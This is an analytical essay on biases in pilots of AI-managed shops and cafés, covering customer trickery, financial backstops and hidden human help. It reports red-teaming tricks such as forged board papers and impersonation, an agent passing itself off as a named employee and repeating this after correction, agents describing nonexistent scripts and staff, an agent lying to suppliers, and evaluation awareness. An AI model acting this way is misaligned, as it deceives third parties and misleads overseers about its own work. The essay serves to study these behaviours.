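After Seymour Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways halved. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and these cost the business the whole price of an item rather than part of it. Seymour refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to go easy on a customer, but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic thought the business may have made money in spite of Seymour, its chief executive. It gave more credit to the compulsory checks, which led to higher prices and longer but more realistic delivery times.

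The customers had changed too. Anthropic wrote that it helped that its employees "had begun to tire of pressuring Claudius for deals". This makes the fall in discounts hard to interpret, because the total depends on both how often people ask and how often the agent agrees. Suppose employees used to ask for 100 discounts a week and got 50, and after an 80% fall they get 10. Claudius has improved if they still ask 100 times, because it now agrees to 10% of requests instead of 50%, but not if they ask only 20 times, because it still agrees to half.

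Anthropic published the change in discounts but not the number of requests, which it could presumably count because they arrived on Slack. Until someone counts them, the 80% change is best read as the combined effect of a better agent and customers losing interest.

Employees asked for fewer discounts but still didn't behave like ordinary shoppers. According to Anthropic, they had mostly moved on to other tricks. Some tried to buy gold bars below the market price. An engineer proposed a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents supported the idea until a colleague told them that a 1958 US law bans onion futures.

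When an employee reported that people were stealing from the fridge, Claudius tried to hire that employee as a security officer for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. It backed off only when somebody else pointed out that it couldn't employ anyone. During a vote on the chief executive's name, Claudius accepted an unsupported claim about how a whole department had voted. It ended up announcing that a staff member called Mihir was now the real chief executive, and the people overseeing the project had to take back control.

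Customers were able to save the agents from the onion contract and the illegal wage because they saw one another's conversations with Claudius on Slack. In an ordinary shop, customers wouldn't hear most of the other negotiations, and few would know about the Onion Futures Act. The open channel also gave tricksters an audience. It's hard to say which effect was larger.

### The Wall Street Journal's newsroom

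After many months, an AI-run shop had come to seem "surprisingly normal" at Anthropic, and attempts to break Claudius had slowed down. The company wanted more *red teaming* (attacking a system on purpose to find its flaws), so it invited a newspaper to try.

The Wall Street Journal's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025) describes the three weeks that followed. At first only a handful of colleagues could message Claudius, which ran on the old Sonnet 3.7, and it refused to buy a PlayStation or sell cigarettes. Then nearly 70 journalists joined the channel. One of them exchanged more than 140 messages with Claudius over several hours and got it to announce two hours of free products. Another cited an invented company rule, and every price fell to zero. The machine was soon more than $1,000 in the red.

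After a week, the newspaper switched to the newer version, with Sonnet 4.5 and Seymour Cash. For a while it rejected price cuts and special requests. Then a reporter produced forged board papers that suspended the chief executive's powers and required the business to stop seeking profit. Claudius warned Seymour that the papers looked fake, but Seymour eventually gave in, and everything was free again.

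The size of the loss depends on when it is measured. The article's full headline put it at hundreds of dollars, but the text mentions more than $1,000. Returning the PlayStation probably explains some of the gap.

The agent coped well with a small crowd and broke down with a larger one. Crowd size may not be the whole explanation, but more users make a breakdown more likely even if no individual becomes more persuasive. Suppose each user has a 2% chance per day of finding a trick that makes everything free. With five users, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10% a day. With 70 users, it is about 76%. One success makes everything free for everyone, since all users pay the same prices.

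Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius also lost track of its goals because its *context window*, the amount of text it can take into account at once, had filled up with instructions and old conversations. A busy shop with honest customers might cause the same problem more slowly. Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's red team, said this version of the model had fewer guardrails than the ones Anthropic offers its users.

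The human oversight was also unusual. The columnist Joanna Stern stocked the machine and, while the older version was running, had to approve its purchases. The PlayStation, a live fish and some wine arrived during that period, so she must have approved them. A shop owner would hardly have approved a games console for an office snack machine, but a columnist had good reason to see what would happen. A decision audit would put much of the responsibility for that purchase on her.

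The journalists' effort is easier to understand as play or reporting than as shopping, because saving a few dollars on snacks doesn't explain spending hours on 140 messages. Anthropic had asked them to test the agent, so they knew what the researchers wanted, whereas Orne's participants had to guess. Graham later praised the journalists as the "most eloquent red teamers that I've ever seen".

### Exploitability and ordinary trade

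People tried to fool the agent or make it misbehave at most of Andon Labs' early machines, and the newsroom was an extreme case. The company's *Safety Report* (August 2025) covers seven vending machines at AI companies and similar firms. The machines ran on six language models, served more than 500 people and made more than $14,000 in sales. On most days, people at each site made several attempts to trick the agent or get it to misbehave. None of the agents made a meaningful profit, even though Andon Labs' staff regularly intervened.

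In one incident, an agent held a "Happy Hour" and sold $50 store credits for $1. A customer asked for a thousand of them, and the agent let him pay the $1,000 bill out of his new credit. It also accepted an order for a Tesla Cybertruck at $1. It estimated that it had taken in $40 for orders that would cost about $493,000 to fill. After a customer it trusted warned it about this, it asked Andon Labs for guidance and cancelled the orders.

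Somebody who orders a truck from an office vending machine doesn't expect to get one. Losses like these would have been impossible if customers had only asked for things they wanted, so the $493,000 figure is almost useless for estimating how much an ordinary shop would lose. Andon Labs conceded that so much trickery could "potentially sacrifice some realism". It thought this was the right tradeoff for now, and said it might move to less hostile settings if models improved and became aware of their unusual situation. An agent that suspects it is being tested might change its behaviour for much the same reasons as a human participant.

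There is a good case for letting people attack these agents, because ordinary shops also have to deal with thieves and the flaws exist whether or not anyone has found them. In another incident, people impersonated a member of Andon Labs' staff and persuaded an agent to sell MacBooks for $5 each. The agent saw only users' names, so it couldn't tell two people with the same name apart. Only the human who had to confirm the final purchase prevented the loss. A year of sales to honest customers might never have revealed this flaw, which a criminal could have exploited from the first day.

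However, "Can people exploit it?" and "How would it do with ordinary customers?" are different questions, and a simple model shows how they fit together. Let *q* be the share of customers who try to trick the agent, *s* the chance that an attempt succeeds, *L* the average loss when it does, and *m* the profit from an honest customer. If failed attempts cost nothing, the average profit per customer is

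(1 − *q*) · *m* − *q* · *s* · *L*.

Suppose an honest customer brings in $1 of profit, one trick in ten succeeds, and each success costs the shop $50. In an office where 30% of customers try a trick, the shop loses an average of 80 cents per customer. With the same agent on a street where 1% try, it makes an average of 94 cents per customer. The shop breaks even when about 17% try.

Operators can estimate *s* and *L* from red teamers' attacks, although the estimate of *s* will probably be too high because red teamers are more skilled and patient than most shoppers. The attacks give no useful estimate of *q*, because the operator asked for them. Operators also can't learn much about *m* from people who order tungsten cubes as a joke. Anthropic's write-up of phase two partly makes this distinction, describing Claudius as much better at good-faith business, such as finding products and setting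 sensible prices, but still easy for hostile testers to exploit.

The share of tricksters could also rise above 1%. If a trick works at one branch of a chain, people will post it online, and every branch that uses the same agent will have the same weakness. An operator can therefore safely rely on a low *q* from a quiet pilot only if *s* · *L* is also low. The operator could easily reduce *L* with a spending limit like the one in the newsroom, where the newer version could place orders of up to $80 on its own.

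### Exploiting an AI that cooperates

Ordinary customers may also treat an AI shopkeeper worse than a human one, even when nobody has invited them to test it. Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm exploitation*, studied this in nine online experiments with small amounts of real money. In their version of the Trust game, if the first player ends the game at once, both players get 30 points. Otherwise, the second player chooses between 70 points each and 100 points for himself with nothing for the first player. A point was worth two cents, so betraying the first player's trust earned the second player an extra 60 cents.

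When the first player was human, 75% of second players shared the money, but only 34% did when it was an AI. The difference wasn't because people expected the AI to be selfish, since 83% had predicted that it would cooperate, compared with 79% for a human partner.

To test whether people simply enjoy beating a machine, the researchers also used a game called Stag Hunt, in which a player who expects the partner to cooperate can beat the partner only by giving up some of his own money. In this game, 80% cooperated with the AI and 86% with a human, a difference small enough to be chance. People seem to have cared more about the money than about winning. In another game, designed so that the partner's cooperation was a pure act of kindness, 43% returned the kindness to a human and 22% to an AI. People who exploited the AI also felt less guilty than those who exploited a human.

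In a variation that comes close to a backstopped shop, Karpus and colleagues told some participants that the AI was earning money for the institution it represented. These participants were still keen to exploit it in the Trust game. A customer at Andon Market who talks Luna into a discount is also taking money from a company, and may feel about as little guilt. The researchers warn that this might change if the loss fell on a particular person. A customer who thought a shop assistant would have to cover the discount might well stop haggling.

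These participants were reacting to their partner being an AI, which customers would also know in most ordinary AI-run shops. Part of what happened to Claudius would therefore also happen in a target deployment. An analyst correcting the Project Vend result should remove the effect of the invitation to play tricks, but shouldn't assume that shoppers would then treat Claudius like a human shopkeeper.

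The games were anonymous, lasted one round, and allowed the selfish choice. They are better evidence about haggling, which is also within the rules, than about forging documents. A regular customer who wants good service next week also has a reason to behave well that the players didn't have.

The effect also varies by country. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (2025), Karpus, Shirai and colleagues repeated two of the games with 600 people in Japan and compared them with the earlier American participants.

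| Share who cooperated | With a human | With an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trust game, second player, United States | 75% | 34% |
| Trust game, second player, Japan | 66% | 56% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, United States | 49% | 36% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, Japan | 41% | 42% |

On a scale from 0 to 6, Japanese participants who had exploited an AI rated their guilt at 2.5 on average, and Americans rated theirs at 0.7. The researchers conclude that people in Japan don't exploit AI more than they exploit other people. That is a little too strong, because the 10-point gap in the Japanese Trust game could reflect a modest effect or none. But the difference between the countries is fairly clear, so a retailer in Tokyo should be wary of using a pilot in San Francisco to estimate theft or haggling.

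### Cheating when nobody is on the other end

Customers can also lie to an AI, for example about a faulty product or a colleague's promise of a discount. *Honesty in the Digital Age* (Maréchal, Cohn and Gesche, 2018) tested whether people lie more to machines. Students in Zurich tossed a coin ten times at home, where nobody could check the results, and earned two Swiss francs for each success they reported. Some reported to a person in a voice call, and others filled in an online form.

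Honest reports would average 50% successes. Callers reported about 54%, so they passed off roughly 7.6% of their losing tosses as wins. People who used the form did this with 23.4% of their losing tosses, about three times as many. People who typed to a person in a chat were about as honest as callers, so speaking aloud wasn't what kept people honest. When an automated system played recordings of the experimenter's voice, people reported 60% successes, which was little better than with the form. Giving an AI shopkeeper a pleasant, human-sounding voice may therefore do little to discourage lying.

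The University of Michigan School of Information gives figures of 9% with a person and 22% with a bot, apparently by combining the call with the chat and the form with the recorded voice. These are estimates of the share of losing tosses that people misreported, though the school describes them as the share of people who cheated.

In a follow-up experiment, people could choose between the call and the form. They split almost evenly, but those who had reported suspiciously good luck in an earlier round were more likely to pick the form. Each additional success they had reported raised the chance by about 4 percentage points. If shoppers sort themselves in the same way, an AI-run shop will get more than its share of dishonest customers, and a pilot would not reveal this even if its testers were carefully recruited to be typical.

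Maréchal and colleagues think people lie less to a person because they care what that person thinks of them. In the office pilots, concern for what others think could have made people lie more. Employees tricked Claudius under their own names in front of their colleagues, who found it funny. The reporter who overthrew Seymour Cash became the hero of her newspaper's article. A person who lied to a shop's AI for a refund would be more likely to keep quiet about it.

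A shop may be able to reduce cheating without hiring more people. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) cites earlier research in which people cheated less in front of a robot or digital avatar than alone, provided it showed some awareness of what was going on, even if it couldn't intervene. Luna has security cameras and a phone line, so it could greet visitors and comment on what they pick up, although some shoppers would find this unpleasant.

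### Losing sales by disclosing the AI

Many honest customers may buy less from an AI. *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo et al., 2019) analysed a field experiment on more than 6,200 customers who received sales calls from either a chatbot or a human worker. When customers didn't know they were talking to a chatbot, it sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When it identified itself as a chatbot before the conversation, purchase rates fell by more than 79.7%.

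If a proficient worker sells to 20 customers in a hundred, the undisclosed chatbot also sells to about 20, the inexperienced worker to five, and the disclosed chatbot to about four. Disclosure alone therefore cut the chatbot's sales by about 80%. Customers who knew it was a chatbot were curt with it and thought it less knowledgeable and empathetic, although its abilities were the same.

This loss would be much larger than the 5% drop in performance that Tong and colleagues found when employees knew their feedback came from an AI. But a sales call is an interruption, and learning that the caller is a machine gives people an easy excuse to end it. Someone who walks into a shop to look at candles already has some interest in buying. The effect on sales calls was also weaker among customers with experience of AI, so it has probably shrunk since 2019.

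Project Vend couldn't have shown an effect like this, because its customers worked for an AI company and enjoyed talking to the agent. A street shop could show one, but only if it were compared with a similar shop run by a human manager.

### Curious visitors and free publicity

Some people buy from an AI because it is an AI. Thirteen days after Andon Market opened, Luna replied to critics who said the shop proved only that people find AI interesting. Luna admitted that some customers came out of curiosity and wrote, "The novelty brings people in once." It also reported that revenue was growing, but at that point nobody could have known how much of the growth came from the stock and how much from news coverage.

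Andon Market's home page advertises coverage by USA Today, NBC News, a local television station and the front page of The New York Times. An ordinary gift shop could not afford that much publicity. If a chain opened five hundred AI-run gift shops, hardly any would get news coverage, so a forecast based on Andon Market's first weeks would be too optimistic for nearly all of them.

However, visitors who come to see an AI may not want what it sells. When Axios visited in April, it called the shop "part store and part social experiment" and described the home decor as mediocre. In September, Slashdot linked to an account of a visit with a headline that included the words "No Customers, Nothing Useful". One visit on a quiet day is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the shop's sales of about 800 products in its first four months. Press attention apparently brought in more sightseers than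 buyers.

The Stockholm café offers a clearer comparison over time. AP (2026) reported in May that the café had taken more than $5,700 since opening in mid-April, which is over $120 a day even if the figure runs to the end of May. Many customers found it amusing to visit a café run by an AI, according to Daily Sabah. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported that six months later the café was getting fewer than ten purchases on most days. Nine purchases would have to average more than $13 each to match the spring figure, which is a lot for coffee and a bun. On many days the café spent at least as much on running the AI model as it took from customers.

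Fading novelty is the obvious explanation for the decline, but there are other possible causes. Mona's mistakes with supplies may have put off potential regulars. The change of season may also have affected trade, and because the café opened in April, there is no earlier November to compare with. A similar café with a human manager would have helped to separate these causes, since it would have had the same weather but no reporters.

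Novelty can make early results look better or worse, depending on how customers respond to it. Customers at Anthropic played tricks on Claudius, so it looked worst at the start and improved partly because people got bored. Mona's sales in Stockholm looked best at the start because the novelty drew people in to buy coffee. An operator who ran both pilots for one month might wrongly conclude that an AI is much better at running cafés than vending machines.

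Luna's test for Andon Market was whether people come back because the shop is good. Card payments would make this fairly easy to measure. If a shop sells 100 items in April and 80 in July, sales seem to be shrinking slowly. But if returning customers bought 5 of the items in April and 50 in July, the shop is losing sightseers and gaining regulars, and July is a much better guide to its future than April.

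## Suppliers, guarantors and hidden human help

A supplier may have to trust a business for months, while a customer who buys a candle at Andon Market only has to trust the shop until it hands over the candle. For example, a bakery that delivers every morning and bills at the end of the month needs to know who will pay if the business runs out of money. In the pilots of 2025 and 2026, the likely payer was a funded company rather than an AI agent. If suppliers offer better terms because of this, the agent will have lower costs than it could have achieved alone and will look like a better buyer than it is.

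### The soft budget constraint

The Hungarian economist János Kornai described the general problem while studying state-owned firms under socialism. A firm has a *soft budget constraint* if it can expect another institution to cover its losses, and a *hard budget constraint* if it must close when it can't pay its own way. In *The Soft Budget Constraint* (1986), Kornai argued that managers who expect a rescue respond less to prices and buy more than they need. The expectation can change their behaviour even if no rescue happens.

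A backer can't easily make an AI manager's budget limit real by promising not to help. Dewatripont and Maskin (1995), in *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies*, showed that someone who has already sunk money into a bad project may still do best by putting in more. Suppose a company has spent $30,000 on an AI-run café, which now owes its suppliers $3,000. The company can't recover the $30,000, but if another six months of research and publicity are worth $10,000 to it, it will pay the $3,000, even if it regrets opening the café. A supplier who can work this out will deliver without a written guarantee.

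Lenders respond to unwritten guarantees. Before 2008, the US government had no legal duty to pay the debts of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, but investors expected it to. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2001 that this expectation lowered the interest rates the two companies paid by about 0.4 percentage points.

A small calculation shows how much a backer could be worth to an AI manager. Let *c* be what the goods cost the supplier, *h* the chance that the business can pay its own bill, and *b* the chance that the backer pays if the business can't. A supplier who sells on credit and wants to break even on average must charge

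*p* = *c* / (*h* + (1 − *h*) · *b*).

If the goods cost $100 and the business has an 80% chance of paying, a supplier with no backer to rely on has to charge $125 to break even. If a backer would pay in 90% of the cases where the business doesn't, the price falls to about $102. The agent's accounts would then show a saving of about $23 that had nothing to do with its negotiating.

A supplier paid before delivery doesn't need to care who would pay if the buyer didn't. So an agent that buys everything from online shops with a payment card gains little from its operator's credit, although it still needs someone to provide the card. The operator's credit should matter most for leases, utilities and wholesale accounts.

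A rich backer can also raise prices. A decorator who learns that a San Francisco AI company is paying may quote a higher price, while another may charge less because he wants to appear in the news coverage. An operator would need records to tell which of these happened.

| What to record | What would suggest that the backer helped |
|---|---|
| Deposits and advance payments | The supplier asks other new businesses to pay first, but not this one |
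| Credit terms | A business with no payment history gets 30 days to pay |
| Quoted prices | The quote falls after the supplier learns who owns the business |
| Refusals to sign | The supplier refuses to deal with the agent until the operator signs or gives a guarantee |
| Changes and cancellations | The supplier waives its usual charges |

As with any backstop, how much the bias matters depends on the deployment being predicted. A wholesaler would give credit to a large supermarket chain whether a person or an AI ran the branch, so the bias matters most for predictions about AI-run businesses that have to survive on their own money.

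### Who was buying for the Stockholm café

The café run by Mona is the best-documented case of an AI manager dealing with outside firms. PYMNTS reported that Andon Labs signed the lease and sent it to Mona, which drew up a list of tasks that included registering the food business and meeting the deadline for a $13,000 deposit. *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish cafe* (Brooks, 2026) reported that Mona then arranged electricity and internet contracts and opened wholesale accounts for bread and pastries.

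Mona couldn't legally be the buyer, because software can't own property or owe money. The Northern Voices' *When Your Boss Is a Bot* notes that the café's website lists Vectorview AB as the operating company. "AB" marks a Swedish limited company, and Vectorview is an earlier name of Andon Labs, whose Y Combinator profile still has "vectorview" in its web address. So the café's suppliers were almost certainly dealing with Andon Labs or a Swedish company it controls.

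The owners of a limited company don't normally have to pay its debts, so if Vectorview AB is a separate company, a bakery with an unpaid bill might have no legal claim on Andon Labs. But the bakery could still reasonably expect to be paid, because Andon Labs sells its services to large AI companies, and leaving a small Stockholm business unpaid would look bad.

### How the café stayed open

The café's budget constraint seems to have been soft. Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) reports that when a reporter visited in June, a screen on the wall showed 18,486 kronor left of the starting 300,000 (about $28,000). The café had lost another 715 kronor that day before lunch. At 715 kronor a day, the remaining money would have lasted about 26 days.

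Tuutti reported that the café was still open in November, though very quiet. Andon Labs probably paid bills that the café couldn't, though the café may instead have found other income or cut its costs. An independent café in the same position would probably have closed over the summer.

Andon Labs may already have added money in the spring. In May, Brooks put the original budget at a little over $21,000, about $7,000 less than the starting amount shown on the screen a month later. The two figures could also cover different things. For example, only one might include the cost of setting up the café.

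The article about the June visit calls the fall in the balance a 93.8% loss, which probably overstates it. Brooks says much of the money went on one-time setup costs. If the $13,000 deposit also came out of Mona's stake, it accounts for 40% to 50% of the fall, and landlords normally return deposits. As with Luna's budget, the true loss depends on which bills the account covered.

Some of the early income came from people who were as interested in the AI as in the coffee. In the first fortnight, a customer paid $952 in advance for 300 coffees to give away, and a start-up paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months. Together these deals make up more than a quarter of the roughly $4,660 that PYMNTS reports for that period, if the total includes them. The man who bought the coffees was also extending credit to the café, because it could have closed before people claimed them.

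The baristas gave it credit too. Mona regularly asked one of them, Kajetan Grzelczak, to cover purchases out of his own pocket, according to Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?*. Andon Labs formally employs the café's staff, so he had good reason to expect repayment. He might have refused if the café's only asset had been a bank balance controlled by Mona. These small loans are easy to miss in the accounts because the café has milk as usual.

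### Late orders, large orders and patient suppliers

PYMNTS reports that Mona missed its main wholesaler's deadlines five times and then had to place expensive emergency orders with a grocery delivery service. One arrived at 5 a.m., and a barista had to come in on his day off. Mona also placed ten orders with a disposable goods supplier within 48 hours, which wasted $106 on delivery. When it made mistakes, it often sent suppliers several emails marked as emergencies to change or cancel an order.

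Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs told Brooks that Mona ordered the surplus gloves and canned tomatoes because it loses track of earlier orders once they drop out of its context window. This is a simpler explanation than Kornai's theory that firms with soft budgets buy too much. A hard budget would make these lapses more costly without fixing Mona's memory.

Some of the large orders may also have been less foolish than they looked. In *Would you take orders from a chatbot?*, Grzelczak told Farrant that he displayed Mona's unneeded purchases on what he called a wall of shame. The 6,000 napkins were among the purchases the press found funniest. Nova News reported that the café drew 50 to 80 customers a day in the spring. At one napkin each, 6,000 would have lasted 75 to 120 days, which is a lot for a small storeroom but not absurd. By November the café had about ten customers a day, and at that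 rate they would last 600 days.

None of the coverage of these events quotes a wholesaler, and Andon Labs doesn't appear to have published the prices, credit terms or refusals Mona received. We don't know whether the disposables supplier called anyone about the ten orders, or whether it knew that an AI had placed them. A supplier that assumed a human had approved each order would have had little reason to ask about them, while one that had never heard of Andon Labs might have taken Mona for a careless new client and asked for payment in advance next time.

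The other 2026 pilots don't fill the gap. At Andon Market, Luna arranged for artists to sell work on consignment. The artists are paid only after a sale, so they give the shop credit in the meantime. This arrangement would be a good test of a backer's effect, because an artist who doubts that the shop will pay can keep the painting. But the reports don't cover what the artists believed. Vendo bought conference supplies for Fortune, but Lichtenberg, who describes the journalists' tricks in detail, says nothing about the sellers.

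### Officials as counterparts

Public officials can respond differently to a person than to a machine. Mona, the AI manager, signed emails to the alcohol licensing department with the name of an Andon Labs employee because it reasoned that officials would answer a human faster. After someone told it to stop, it did it again with another colleague's name. Any quick reply it got this way would be evidence of how officials treat Andon Labs' staff rather than an AI manager.

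Some tasks in Swedish bureaucracy also need a human, because many online services require BankID, an electronic identity that belongs to a person. Mona could apply for outdoor seating by itself because the police service didn't require BankID, according to the Andon Labs post quoted by Willison (2026). The police still sent the application back, because Mona had drawn a sketch of a street it had never seen. When a service does require BankID, a person has to log in, and a report that "the AI obtained the permits" should name that person.

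Lukas Petersson told Fortune that the café had passed a Swedish labour inspection. This is reassuring about the staff's conditions, but Andon Labs was the employer, and Petersson didn't say how much of the paperwork or arrangements the inspectors checked came from Mona.

### When the operator plays the supplier

The first phase of Project Vend had no independent wholesalers. Claudius's email tool couldn't send real mail, and Andon Labs played the wholesalers it tried to email without telling it, as Anthropic disclosed in its account of the trial. This was sensible for a first test because no real firm had to deal with the agent's mistakes, but it limits what the result can show.

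Claudius used a real web search and quickly found two sellers of Dutch products when someone asked for a brand of chocolate milk, which is fair evidence that it could find suppliers. But the trial provides no evidence that those sellers would have answered its emails, given it credit or tolerated its changes of mind. When Claudius fell out with Andon Labs and threatened to look for "alternative options for restocking services", it had no other service to switch to. A real restocking firm might have apologised, or dropped a rude customer with a small account.

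Claudius was told in its instructions that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero, and that Andon Labs charged by the hour for physical work but answered questions for free. Few small shops can ask their suppliers unlimited questions for free. The threat of bankruptcy was not always real, since the later newsroom kiosk kept operating after it was more than $1,000 in the red.

### Blocked messages and staff rescues

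When an agent can send messages to the outside world, its operator has to decide which ones to let through. Andon Labs' safety report of August 2025 describes a customer who pretended to have a $1 million budget and asked a vending agent for new language-processing algorithms. The agent wrote an email to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that called its vending business a "B2B services company" and asked to license the university's research, but a human reviewer stopped it.

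The business therefore had no embarrassing exchange with MIT on its record, although the agent had made the mistake. An analyst should count the email as a failure of the agent's judgement, but shouldn't assume it would have caused a disaster, since MIT might have ignored it.

Willison thinks operators should have a human review every outbound action that affects other people. He objects that suppliers and police officers never agreed to take part in the café experiment. He has a good point, particularly about the police, who can't charge a careless applicant extra or drop him as a client. But a pilot that follows his advice measures the agent and its reviewer together, so the operator has to record what the reviewer changed.

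Other help was less visible than a blocked email. Andon Labs' staff reminded agents that they were supposed to make a profit and asked them to consider whether their plans were feasible. The safety report calls this an effective counterweight to customers' constant requests. Staff also placed orders and issued refunds by hand. At the Stockholm café, a woman from Andon Labs who lives nearby looks after the till and the technical side, though she rarely comes in.

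One accident showed how much an agent could depend on such help. Customers were asking for refunds, and for a while Andon Labs' staff didn't respond. The agent acting as chief executive filled its notes with talk of a "nuclear payment apocalypse" and created many useless tasks. In a normal week, the refunds would have gone out and nobody would have learned how the agent reacts to a delay. An ordinary company might give the agent its own refund tool, so this breakdown is better evidence of how the agent reacts to unresponsive humans than of how it handles refunds.

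Lichtenberg describes the premise of the original vending machine as running a business "with no human input". The safety report mentions that staff regularly intervened, but not how often or how much money this saved, so readers can't estimate how the agents would have done alone.

### What Wizard-of-Oz researchers learned about hidden help

Designers of talking machines have used hidden human help since the early 1980s, when J. F. Kelley named the method "Wizard of Oz" at Johns Hopkins University. He was developing CAL, a program that let office workers manage their calendars by typing ordinary English. In the first trials, the program couldn't process language, so a hidden experimenter answered in its place. Kelley used what people typed to build the program's vocabulary. In later trials, the program answered what it could, and the experimenter stepped in only when it failed.

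Kelley then tested CAL without the human helper. In *An Iterative Design Methodology for User-Friendly Natural Language Office Information Applications* (1984), he reported that it responded correctly to 86% to 97% of requests, depending on how strictly he counted. None of the AI manager pilots seems to have published results from a comparable final stage, in which the agent works without human help.

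*Wizard of Oz Studies* (Dahlbäck, Jönsson and Ahrenberg, 1993) explains why a person can't just sit at a keyboard and pretend to be a computer. People type slowly, make small spelling mistakes and adapt to what the other person means, while computers of the time answered quickly and consistently but were rigid. The hidden person, called the wizard, needs rules, practice and software with prepared answers to stay within the limits of the system he is imitating, because otherwise the study shows how people talk to a clever human.

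If a future chain will have one supervisor for fifty shops, the people helping the AI manager in a pilot should know and do about as much as that supervisor could.

Researchers often fail to report what their wizards did. Riek's *Wizard of Oz Studies in HRI* (2012) reviewed 54 experiments on human-robot interaction published from 2001 to 2011. About 91% limited what the wizard could say or do, but only 11% limited what the wizard could perceive or understand. About 5% reported training the wizard, and just two measured the wizard's mistakes. About a quarter used the method repeatedly while improving the robot, as Kelley had.

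The wizard can now be a language model instead of a person. *On LLM Wizards* (Fang, Arechiga and colleagues, 2024) describes two studies in which a language model played the part of a technology that didn't exist yet. This is cheaper than hiring people, but the researchers warn that the model's own tendencies can affect the results, so someone has to check how well it plays the role. Language models can also assist in field pilots. Andon Labs used them to watch its vending agents and report suspicious behaviour, so a human who corrected an agent may have been acting on a second AI's report.

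### Participants who know about the wizard

A pilot reverses the usual Wizard-of-Oz arrangement, because the staff know about the humans behind the machine. But the baristas at the Stockholm café can't tell which of Mona's messages a human has prompted or read.

In a Wizard of Oz study, where a hidden person plays the part of the machine, the researcher worries that participants will discover that person. A pilot's operator also has to worry that people will imagine human involvement where there is none, for example by assuming that somebody at Andon Labs has approved a strange order. The operator could test for this by showing a barista ten messages from Mona and asking which ones he thinks a person read before they were sent. Simply asking whether he suspected human involvement would be pointless. With the licensing officials, the deception was reversed, because Mona passed itself off as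 a human.

The agent can also be deceived, and it may notice. Claudius had been told in its instructions that it was using email, but it discovered that it was using Slack. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for humans. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) reported that the model remarked on being tested in about 13% of transcripts from an automated audit. When researchers suppressed the internal signals linked to this awareness, the model misbehaved more in some tests. More capable models released since then are probably at least as good at spotting a test. This matters particularly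 in dealings with suppliers. Brooks reports that an agent in Andon Labs' vending simulation lied to suppliers about competitors' prices, and an agent that suspects its suppliers aren't real may lie more readily than one that thinks a person will lose money. It may also behave unusually well because it thinks someone is grading it. The operator should therefore search the agent's reasoning and notes for remarks about tests or simulations, although their absence doesn't prove that the agent suspected nothing.

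### An intervention log

Riek proposed guidelines for what robot researchers should report about the robot, the user, the wizard and the setting. With small changes, the items about the wizard cover most of what an intervention log should record.

| What robot researchers should report | What a pilot's operator should log |
|---|---|
| Who the wizard was | Who helped, and whether they were from the operator, the shop's staff or the public |
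| The wizard's training and instructions | The rules for stepping in, written before the pilot starts |
| What the wizard could perceive | What the helper knew that the agent didn't |
| What the wizard could do | Whether the helper gave a hint, gave an order or did the task |
| The wizard's mistakes | Interventions that a second reviewer thinks were wrong |
| What participants believed | Whether the worker, customer or supplier knew that a human had stepped in |

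The sample entries below use real incidents from the pilots. The last column is a judgement, so someone other than the helper should fill it in.

| What happened | Type of help | Who helped | Probable result without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna kept reordering bottled water, and someone asked if the shop needed any | Prompted | Andon Labs' finance manager | More spending on water |
| Mona signed official emails with an employee's name | Corrected, but Mona did it again | Unreported, presumably Andon Labs' staff | Officials go on believing that they are dealing with a person |
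| A vending agent wrote to MIT about licensing algorithms | Blocked | A human reviewer | A pointless email and perhaps no reply |
| Mona missed a deadline and its replacement order came at 5 a.m. | Rescued | A barista on his day off | Nobody to take the delivery, and probably fewer items on the menu |

The log should include the barista's help even though he doesn't work on the AI. If it records only the engineers' work, readers will give Mona too much credit for keeping the café stocked.

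An operator should also record how much time people spent looking for mistakes. Suppose staff stepped in on 40 of the agent's 500 decisions in the first month and 10 of 500 in the third. The agent may have improved, or the staff may have got bored and stopped reading its messages. If they spent 20 hours a week on review in both months, improvement is the better explanation. If review fell from 20 hours to two, the decline is only weak evidence of improvement. A second reviewer could check a random sample of the decisions that staff left unchanged and count the errors the first reviewer missed.

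The agent shouldn't keep this log itself. When a member of Andon Labs' staff asked a vending agent running on GPT-5 how it placed orders on Amazon, it described a script that filled the shopping cart and then waited for a human to click the final button. A human did click the button, but the script didn't exist, though the agent gave its name and a list of inputs when pressed for details. Another agent, running on a smaller model, invented a four-person pricing team that it said reviewed every price change. An analyst who relied on these accounts would have credited the first agent with work it hadn't done and looked for human help from the invented team.

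## Working out which way a result is biased, and by how much

An operator who has logged every intervention and interviewed the people involved knows how the pilot differed from ordinary business, but still has to work out how much those differences affected the results. If a pilot shop reports a profit of $400 a week, an ordinary shop with the same agent might earn more, less or nothing.

### The formula

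A pilot's outcome can be written as *Y*(*a*, *b*, *h*), where:

- *Y* is the outcome, such as weekly profit;
- *a* is the agent, meaning the language model together with its instructions, memory and tools;
- *b* is what workers, customers and suppliers believe about the agent and the people behind it;
- *h* is the help that humans give the agent, including any costs they pay for it.

With a small p for the pilot and a small t for the target deployment, the bias is

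E[*Y*(*a*, *b*ₚ, *h*ₚ)] − E[*Y*(*a*, *b*ₜ, *h*ₜ)].

E stands for an average over many repetitions. We could run the same pilot hundreds of times and average the profits. We could also average the same agent's profits across hundreds of ordinary shops, where people have ordinary beliefs and humans give the usual amount of help. The bias is the pilots' average minus the ordinary shops' average. If it is positive, the pilot makes the agent look better than it is.

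A real pilot is only one of those hundreds of repetitions, so both luck and bias affect its result. Repeating the pilot would average out the luck but not the bias.
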